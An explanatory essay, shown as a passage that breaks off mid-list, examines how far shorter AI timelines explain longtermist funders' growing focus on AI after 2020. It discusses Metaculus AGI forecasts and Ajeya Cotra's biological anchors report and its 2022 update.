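# How far shorter AI timelines explain the longtermist shift toward AI after 2020

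## AI timelines and longtermist priorities in 2020

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some very high level of ability, such as being able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. From about 2015, a small network of longtermist philanthropic funders and career advisers came to see advanced AI as one of the main threats to humanity's future. Between 2020 and 2026, forecast dates for such AI moved decades earlier, and the network put much more of its money and effort into AI. AI was already at or near the top of the network's priorities before the forecasts changed, which is one difficulty with the obvious explanation that shorter timelines caused the shift.

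### What an AI timeline measures

A careful AI timeline forecast spreads probability over many years, though headlines usually give only the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. For a 2014 paper, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers for the years by which the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They defined the term as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Forecasts with the same median can differ widely about the near term. Suppose two forecasters both name 2060 as their median, but one puts the chance of arrival before 2036 at 10% and the other at 2%. That fivefold difference matters to a funder deciding what to support this decade, who cares mostly about those early years.

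The target of the forecast matters too. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though forecasters draw the line in different places. Open Philanthropy, the largest longtermist funder, preferred a different target, transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the organisation he then led as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that left much to judgement, he added a more concrete test that a system could pass in any of three ways:

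- It could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drove such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

AGI is defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by its effect on the world. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did while remaining poor at much else. It would then be transformative without being AGI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises the terms "AGI" and "human-level AI" on related grounds, because they direct most of the concern at systems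 that are human-like or very general. Karnofsky thought that AGI would very probably be transformative as well. A person's date for transformative AI should therefore normally be no later than their date for AGI, so comparing a 2016 forecast of transformative AI with a 2025 forecast of AGI does not measure a change of mind.

Readers tended to underestimate how large a change "transformative" meant. Open Philanthropy later published a note charting six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history, in which the change after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the change after the Black Death or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy also clarified in the note that the forecast was for when developments in AI would more or less lock in such a change, and that the effects could come later.

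### Longtermism and the choice of causes

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives a deliberately oversimplified argument for longtermism. If humanity lasts another 100 million years, with one generation per century, a million generations are still to come. Those people cannot vote or buy anything, so present institutions give their interests little weight. An existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, threatens all of them at once. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but vastly worse if future people count too.

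Longtermists still have to choose among risks, and they do so with a test that other philanthropists could also use. Open Philanthropy looks for causes that are important (they affect many people substantially), neglected (they get little attention for their size) and tractable (more money or work would bring progress). 80,000 Hours uses the same criteria but calls them scale, neglectedness and solvability. Todd expects climate change to be hugely destructive, but he finds nothing in the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to suggest that it would end civilisation, and he puts the world's total climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year. On this test, climate change therefore ranks below risks that could end civilisation and that few people work on.

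### The organisations that decide

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it had directed more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving 2025). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and for most of its history Open Philanthropy worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Even in 2024, other donors supplied only about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed, so a change in its priorities can come from very few people.

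In January 2018, Open Philanthropy described a plan to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own moral outlook, rather than rank all its grants on one scale. Some buckets would choose grants by their effect on the long-run future, others by the good they do for people or animals in the nearer term. The longtermist buckets would probably receive at least half of the money, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. Within the longtermist share, AI competes for money with pandemics rather than malaria nets. AI grants can therefore grow because total giving or the longtermist share grows, even if nobody changes their view of how AI compares with pandemics. Shorter AI timelines bear most directly on how longtermists divide their own share.

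80,000 Hours influences where people work more than where money goes. Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it to advise on which careers do the most good, and it has ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016. It is not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which supports it with grants, and it names Coefficient Giving among the sources that inform its rankings. Its agreement with Open Philanthropy is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent organizations would be.

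The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019, mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several recommenders each state how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and an algorithm lets them take turns allotting funds to whatever they value most. The funders decide how far to defer to each recommender. The procedure favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The fund's round in the second half of 2023 came to about $21 million, including a linked grant programme. Some of that went to SecureDNA and SecureBio, which work against engineered pandemics, but most of the fund's grants go to reducing AI risk, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

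The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its areas of interest included AI and pandemics. It collapsed that November when the exchange went bankrupt.

### Karnofsky's forecast of 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". He gave no median, and his estimate was compatible with a median of either 2045 or 2090.

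Karnofsky acknowledged that the evidence was weak. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean), which fitted his view, but he suspected that they had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long conversations with three young AI researchers who were friends of his, Dario Amodei (now chief executive of Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other researchers, they listed the core unsolved problems in AI. The list was not clearly long, and no item clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined judgement pointed to a probability of 10% or more. He included the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

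His case for funding AI rested on the usual criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness, and depended partly on when transformative AI might arrive. On importance, he thought the stakes were so far above those of any issue in Open Philanthropy's US policy work that they outweighed the likelihood that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years. Tractability had been his biggest doubt, because he had long given weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became transformative that safety research done now would be useless. A real chance of arrival within 20 years weakened that argument, though he had also come to think that much of the technical work was worth doing whatever the date. Neglectedness did not depend on the date. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) had found two small institutes in the field, each with a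 budget of about $1 million a year, and a couple of newer groups.

Karnofsky also said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area because of the stakes, but with a lower priority. He called a 20-year window "urgent" for a philanthropist because money that builds up a new field can take a very long time to pay off. His claim about what he would have done deserves some caution because it is hypothetical, though he had no obvious reason to misrepresent it.

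In 2016, Open Philanthropy mostly committed senior staff time to AI. Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make and expected that it might be a long time before large sums went out. Some of the later growth in AI grants may therefore have happened because the field had grown enough to use the money.

### The position before GPT-3

Biosecurity was the other main longtermist cause. It covers work to prevent or limit pandemics, especially those that engineered pathogens might cause. 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. Todd's case for working on them doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. He argues that natural pandemics arise every few decades while bioengineering gets cheaper each year, so more and more people could make a pathogen worse than any nature has produced. As early as 2006, *The Guardian* ordered segments of smallpox DNA by mail. Todd also thinks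 the problem is unusually solvable, because laboratories can sequence waste water to catch a new pathogen early, governments can stockpile protective equipment, and ultraviolet lamps can sterilise the air in buildings.

In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, which was circulating by mid-May 2020, Karnofsky listed AI and biosecurity among Open Philanthropy's focus areas, along with criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research and effective altruism. Grant recommendations for 2019 totaled more than $200 million, including those to GiveWell's top charities. Karnofsky still thought it reasonably likely that longtermist giving would receive over half of all capital.

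The same review shows that Open Philanthropy was already testing its own forecast. A research team had set out to examine several questions about AI risk, but each took longer than expected. It set the others aside for the time being to focus on whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades, and three reports were in late stages. Staff at 80,000 Hours also expected AGI to be fairly distant. When 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was plausible, it added that this was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.

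### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In May 2020, the AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with a familiar design but about a hundred times larger than its predecessor, and in June it opened the model to outside developers. GPT-3 showed that such a model could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that showed the general public that a language model could answer questions, write and program on request in ordinary conversation.

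The effects of GPT-3 and ChatGPT on longtermist priorities are hard to isolate because each appeared around the same time as another major event. GPT-3 came out in the first months of COVID-19, when pandemics were getting widespread attention. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, so longtermists suddenly lost funding just as public interest in AI surged. Funders also influenced the movement's growth. The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* attributes the movement's standing in leading AI companies during the 2010s partly to its close ties with major donors, and attributes its move from niche to mainstream in the 2020s partly to that standing.

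After 2020, forecasters shortened their AI timelines and longtermists shifted resources toward AI. Did the shorter timelines cause the shift in funding, and did they justify it?

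## The falling dates on Metaculus

The most complete running record of expectations about AGI comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform open to anybody. Its users have forecast the arrival of AGI since January 2020, so their changes of mind can be matched to particular events. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, their date for one version of AGI moved earlier by about 25 years. Much of that change came before ChatGPT, and people who followed the forecasts disagreed about what the change meant.

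### From many forecasts to one date

For a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability curve over the possible years, which counts until they change or withdraw it. Metaculus combines the curves into a community forecast, giving recent curves more weight and normally excluding bots. The headline date is the median of that forecast. The site also shows the dates by which the chance reaches 25% and 75%.

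Metaculus ranks the current forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, so on a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 200 forecasts carry about nine-tenths of the weight. The headline date therefore mostly reflects recent forecasters, and a burst of newcomers can move it quickly.

Forecasters on Metaculus earn points for accuracy and build up a public record, rather than buying and selling as they would on a prediction market. Metaculus argues that the combined forecast deserves trust because individual errors tend to cancel out, provided the whole group does not share a bias.

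### What the two questions require

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on January 18, 2020. A commenter under Chris Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) quoted the small print. A single system must pass four tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- It passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the standard of the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
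- It scores at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that a reader needs common sense to interpret.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

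The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on August 23, 2020, about three months after OpenAI described GPT-3. It sets four tests, which only some people need to be able to pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded their wording in March 2026. The first is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges are told to ask hard questions and unmask the machine. In the second, the system is given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, and must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car or an equivalent. The third requires an average of at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions from many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The last requires at least 90% on a benchmark of programming problems called APPS.

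A mirror of the question on another site, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, preserves an older version that also required at least 75% in every exam subject. The Metaculus question no longer had that requirement by March 2026. Removing it should bring the date slightly forward even if nobody changes their mind about AI, but the change is far too small to explain a move of decades.

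Both questions are about when somebody will publicly announce such a system, which could be later than when it first exists. Neither is about transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

### The medians from 2020 to 2026

Some of the dated readings below come from Metaculus itself, and others from people who recorded the forecasts at the time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave figures for both questions in spring 2023 and compared them with earlier ones. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, noted a sudden fall in the weak median, and commenters added its earlier highs and lows. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) is a blogger's log of the same median.

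| Date of reading | Weak question | Strict question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Leong |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| April 21, 2022 | January 2032 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| December 9, 2022 | October 2027 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
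| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| About December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| About February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 20, 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
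| Between November 10 and early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The decades-long fall was over by the spring of 2023. Since then the strict median has mostly stayed between 2030 and 2033. It rose by about three years during 2025 and fell by about the same amount in the second half of 2026, so its value in late 2026 is within two weeks of its value in early 2025. The time left until the median date still shrank as the years passed, from more than eight years in the spring of 2023 to less than three and a half in late 2026.

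The weak median has fared worse. January 2026 passed with the question still open, and by the middle of that year the median had slipped to June 2028. Some slippage is normal, because a median of January 2026 leaves a 50% chance of a later date, and every year without an arrival pushes the remaining probability further out. Still, a slip of about two and a half years in little more than three suggests that the crowd of 2023 was somewhat too confident about this set of tests.

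### Which releases fit the fall

The timing of GPT-3's release fits the first, temporary fall. The weak median dropped from about 2050 to 2032 in the months around the release, although only about 20 people had forecast on the question in early 2020. By October 2021 the median had risen to 2047. One commenter under Leong's 2022 post wondered whether forecasters had lengthened their timelines because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

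The strict median also drifted later through 2021. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where Leong's 2023 post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* also appeared, plotted it and saw an upside-down V that peaked around December 2021. One found the month puzzling, because five impressive systems or results came out in the spring of 2022 but none as early as December, and much research in 2021 had shown that larger models kept getting better. Another pointed to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step and was starting to attract notice around then. Others thought the data were too noisy to date the turn to a month, and that a single steep drop in early 2022 fit them just as well as a long slide.

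The readings of the weak median favour the single drop. It stood at about 2042 before Leong's post of April 12, 2022, at 2036 on that day and at January 2032 nine days later. Three announcements had come in the two weeks before the post:

- Chinchilla was a finding by the AI company DeepMind that existing language models had trained on far too little text for their size, so that the same computation could produce a much better model.
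- PaLM was a very large language model from Google.
- DALL-E 2, from OpenAI, made pictures from written descriptions.

By June 19 the median date on the weak AGI question had reached January 2029. DeepMind had meanwhile released Flamingo, which answered questions about images, and Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato in particular may have influenced forecasters, because the question requires one system to do several unrelated things.

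ChatGPT explains much less of the fall. On December 9, 2022, nine days after its release, the weak median was October 2027, about a year and a half earlier than in July. The blogger who kept the log doubted that ChatGPT had moved the median by much. By then, about nine-tenths of the fall between the early spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023 had already happened. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can account for little more than the last two years of the nearly 17-year fall.

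By the summer of 2022, anyone who followed Metaculus had a reason to expect AGI sooner, but public interest surged only after November. That order helps to separate the two possible influences on longtermists. At least one reader, Leong, drew a conclusion about priorities directly from the forecast. He wrote in April 2022 that the update made it important to prepare for short timelines, for instance by speeding up work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

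### Extrapolating the trend

LessWrong commenters extrapolated the forecasts on the strict question to estimate when the predicted date of AGI would meet the current date. A straight line through all the data fell by 5.5 forecast years per calendar year and met the current date on October 9, 2025. Gabe M, one of the commenters, fitted a line only to the forecasts from 2022 onward and found that it fell by 16 years per year. Because the calendar also moves forward by one year per year, the gap was closing at 17 years per year. A gap of about ten years would therefore close in seven months, putting AGI's arrival on October 31, 2023.

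Gabe M offered the date with evident irony, and another commenter replied that the choice of model can settle the conclusion in advance. A line fitted through a single sudden drop slopes steeply even if the date will not fall any further. A well-made forecast also has no predictable trend to extend, because forecasters who can foresee that their median will be much earlier in six months should move it now. Some people in the debate put this as a rule that if you are going to update, you should update all the way. One commenter answered that most people had only just been able to try the new AI models, and that early reports had sounded like ordinary hype.

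### Who was forecasting, and why

During the rapid fall of April 2022, about 60 new forecasters joined the weak question in a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by roughly a fifth. Over a month the total rose from 284 to 354. Basil Halperin, commenting under Leong's 2022 post, noted that earlier forecasters may have changed their minds, or people who already expected AGI soon may have joined. The second explanation is a serious possibility because of how forecasts are weighted. With 354 forecasts, the newest 60 carry about four-fifths of the weight, so newcomers could have moved the median a long way even if nobody else changed their forecast. Another commenter suspected that new papers and alarmed posts on LessWrong had drawn the newcomers in, and could not tell thoughtful updating from panic.

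Halperin replied that newcomers' views are information too, and that a market with real money would treat both kinds of change alike. Some evidence also suggests that newcomers did not cause all of the fall. In July 2020, Metaculus asked what date its top forecasters would, two years later, expect for AGI. According to Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), the crowd's final guess was May 2035, and the answer turned out to be June 2030. If that referred to the weak question, as seems likely since the strict one did not yet exist, the date from the forecasters with the best records was only about 15 months later than the general median of March 2029.

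Self-selection is harder to answer. People who forecast AGI in their spare time are probably more interested in AI, and more impressed by it, than other people, and they read many of the same blogs. If that gives them a shared bias, combining their forecasts will not remove it. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, which covered 259 AI questions, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. Surveys of AI researchers and panels of superforecasters avoid part of this problem by choosing whom to ask.

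The reward for accuracy is also small and distant. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site averages a forecaster's score over a question's whole scheduled life, counting zero for any time left after the question resolves early. The strict question is due to close in December 2199. If AGI arrives in 2030, even a forecaster who was right from the start will earn about a twentieth of the points that equally good forecasts would earn on a question that ran to its closing date. Forecasters cannot raise their expected score by reporting a date they do not believe, but the rule gives them little reason to spend much time on the forecast. One critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* also complained that an expert cannot stake more than someone who is making things up. The usual defence is that equal votes limit the influence of a few very confident people.

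### The track record

Guy Raveh, replying to Leong in 2023, said that these forecasts were no more reliable than chance. Vasco Grilo gave Brier scores that could support this claim. A Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the community forecast scored 0.240 six months before the answer came and 0.254 a year before, though the second figure is based on only 13 questions.

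Three Metaculus staff members, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, published a rebuttal. They calculated a community score of 0.207 on all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, averaged over each question's lifetime. On 88 questions with a number or date as the answer, the community scored 0.096 on a comparable measure, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly. They also calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on the 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

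A reader pointed out the conflict of interest and asked for the data. Even so, the rebuttal is convincing against the charge of mere chance, but it does little to support forecasts that look ten or thirty years ahead. Grilo could find only one AI question with a forecast made three years in advance that could be scored. The staff conceded that a good record on AI questions in general does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

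Gabriel Mukobi, another participant in the 2023 exchange, defended the medians more modestly, as rough averages of informed opinion, useful for seeing how it changes but no substitute for one's own reasoning. When the research group Epoch combined several judgement-based timelines, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, more than it gave Karnofsky's forecast but less than it gave that of Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters.

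### Passing the tests without changing the world

Ryan Carey warned in April 2022 that the weak question's four tasks were almost solved, and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. David Mathers similarly argued a year later that both questions rest on technical benchmarks that matter little in themselves, and that forecasters presume passing them goes along with the abilities people care about. On this view, a good part of the 2022 drop in the forecast dates may have been a change of opinion about benchmarks.

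Leong accepted the criticism in part. He thought a forecasting contest needs objective criteria and a system that met them would have immense implications anyway. The requirement that one system pass all four tests gives his view some support, since it rules out a bundle of specialised programs. But the tests have become outdated. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, ended as "Ambiguous", so the weak question's Turing test refers to a standard that the contest may never settle.

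The strict question can fail in the opposite direction. It would stay open if an AI could do the work of scientists and programmers but could not build the model Ferrari, although such a system could easily be transformative by Karnofsky's test. There is a hint of this in the forecasts. Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and in the autumn of 2026 the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the median date for the strict question's "general AI". In October 2025 the same sum put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Medians from different groups do not add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against 1,900 for the strict one. But the order would make sense if many forecasters expected the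 model car to be the last test an AI would pass.

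## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and its 2022 update

A Metaculus median combines many judgements without showing the assumptions behind them. Open Philanthropy wanted a forecast whose assumptions could be examined, partly to test Karnofsky's view that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), by staff researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when somebody could afford that much. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, so GPT-3 came out as she was finishing. Although she called the report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share its charts on social media, it became the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s.

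Cotra needed a more precise definition of transformative AI than AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, she defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. By this definition, chatbots could be used in every office without being transformative.

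### The brain as a yardstick

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a huge number of examples. The usual measure of the work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Cotra put 65% of her weight on three versions of one idea, which is to imagine a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain and ask what it would take to train it with the methods of 2020. The answer is a product of three numbers:

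training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount is three or four words. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra took 10^15 as her central figure and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. Her network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and experiments with language models suggested that the number of training examples needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

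Cotra was most uncertain about the length of an example, which she called the effective horizon. This is roughly how long a model must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while a model that runs a company might wait years. For a brain-sized network, each second of horizon requires very roughly 10^30 FLOP. Cotra's medium horizon centres on about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Her short horizon centres on half a minute and her long one on a year, so the long one requires about a million times as much computation as the short one.

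Cotra argued that training might require long horizons. A model that could take over most jobs, or do the hardest parts of science, would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as quickly as people do. Standard training is far less efficient than that. GPT-3 was trained on some 3,000 years' worth of text and was still less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. Developers would therefore have to train a model to be a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution did this for humans and other animals over generations that lasted months or years, so each training example might need to be about as long. Nobody had demonstrated anything close to this kind of meta-learning by 2020, but Cotra calculated that even a model far smaller than a mouse's brain would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to learn to master new video games as fast as a person. That would have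 cost around $200 million, which could explain why nobody had tried.

Several tricks might shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for a good next step without waiting for the final result. Developers can cut a long job into short steps and train on those. Some skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, beat strong players in matches of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of only about two minutes.

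### The other anchors and their weights

The other anchors come more directly from biology. By age 32, a person's brain has run for about a billion seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP per second makes 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought a computer would need about a thousand times more, because models learn from far more data than people do. The highest estimate comes from evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, doing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

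The genome anchor assumes a network with as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, 750 million rather than hundreds of trillions. Such a network would need far fewer training examples, though Cotra assumed that each would last years. She doubted that researchers could design anything so compact, but kept the anchor because it might show how much of a model's training needs long examples.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training FLOP | Weight |
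|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
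| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor low weight partly because of an argument about markets. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. If ten thousand times more were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would probably have bought that much computation already, or at least be earning far more from AI than any company was. Cotra therefore ruled out amounts below AlphaStar's and discounted those up to 10^27 FLOP, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. The same facts could also mean that the algorithms of 2020 were poor and had much room to improve, if a person reaches adult competence on 10^24 FLOP and models with a similar budget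 fall far short.

Cotra acknowledged that the weights depend on intuitions that vary from person to person. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* called the report the most useful of its kind, but pointed out that the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and doubted that it should make anybody much less uncertain about the date. This criticism is fair for the whole range. But the cost of computation was falling fast enough that needing ten times more meant waiting only a few more years, so even a very wide range of FLOP gave a usable range of years.

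### From computation to a year

Three trends close the gap between the computation a model needs and the computation somebody can buy.

- Better algorithms reduce the FLOP required. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra slowed this to a halving every two to three years, because nobody can directly optimise for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.
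- Cheaper hardware means more FLOP per dollar. She assumed that the price halves every two and a half years, from a starting point in 2025 of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.
- Richer developers buy more of it. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

The medium horizon shows how the trends combine. By 2045 the price of computation would have halved eight times since 2025, and a dollar would buy about 10^20 FLOP. Spending would have reached its ceiling of 1% of American output. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts that share at $233 billion in 2021, and growth of 3% a year would make it roughly $470 billion by 2045. The largest affordable training run would then be about 5 × 10^31 FLOP. Better algorithms would have halved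 the requirement every two and a half years for 25 years, cutting it about a thousandfold, from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. On these settings, the medium-horizon model becomes affordable around 2044 or 2045. Cotra ran the same comparison across the full range of each anchor, and assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### The result in 2020

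According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra's model put the chance that transformative AI would be affordable at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. The model's estimate for 2036 was 17% or 18%, and she settled on about 15%. She thought the method's estimates were too high for the next few years, because of possible unexpected obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

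She also published a cautious and a bold version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares these with the best guess and shows that reasonable changes to the inputs moved the chance of arrival by 2036 from 2% in the cautious version to 45% in the bold one, and the median from 2090 to 2040. The spread matters more to a funder than the median, because AI is a long-term research problem if the chance by 2036 is 2% but close to an emergency if it is 45%.

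The new estimate for 2036 was just above Karnofsky's floor of 10%. In 2021 Karnofsky, who then led the largest longtermist funder, summarized its main forecast for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He rounded the figures slightly, to more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055, and said his own best guesses were similar. The forecast felt to him more likely to be too late than too early, especially in its treatment of long tasks, but he kept it because he preferred to err on the side of caution.

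### The update of August 2022

Cotra published a revised personal forecast two years after finishing the report. The 2020 figures are her own overall view at the time, except for the 8%, which is the model's output.

| Transformative AI by | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Cotra's median moved ten years closer, much less than the forecast on the weak Metaculus question moved in the spring of 2022. But her probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 more than doubled. She calculated that what she had observed and thought since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The update came almost four months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused it.

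Cotra listed her reasons for shortening her timelines roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including most scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, for example, AI systems that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

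One reader objected that this treats human labour as the main limit on AI research, when much of the recent progress had come from applying simple techniques with enormous amounts of computation. If computation is the main limit, a thousand AI systems doing research would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. The size of the speed-up, and so the importance of her first reason, depends on which of the two limits research more.

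Her second reason, which followed from the first, was that an AI that writes code for AI research may not need meta-learning, the ability to master unfamiliar skills quickly. It would have an enormous stock of code to learn from, and a program gives quick feedback on whether it works. She had seen little sign that meta-learning was coming to require less computation, but she now thought the first transformative models could do without it, which made short horizons more plausible. She also gave explicit weight to a case she had underrated in 2020, that training might take little more computation than scaling up a language model such as GPT-3 to the size of a brain.

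Other reasons came from the world outside her model:

- Companies that earn money from AI will invest more in chips and algorithms, and AI systems will do part of the research, so progress may speed up instead of following the old trend.
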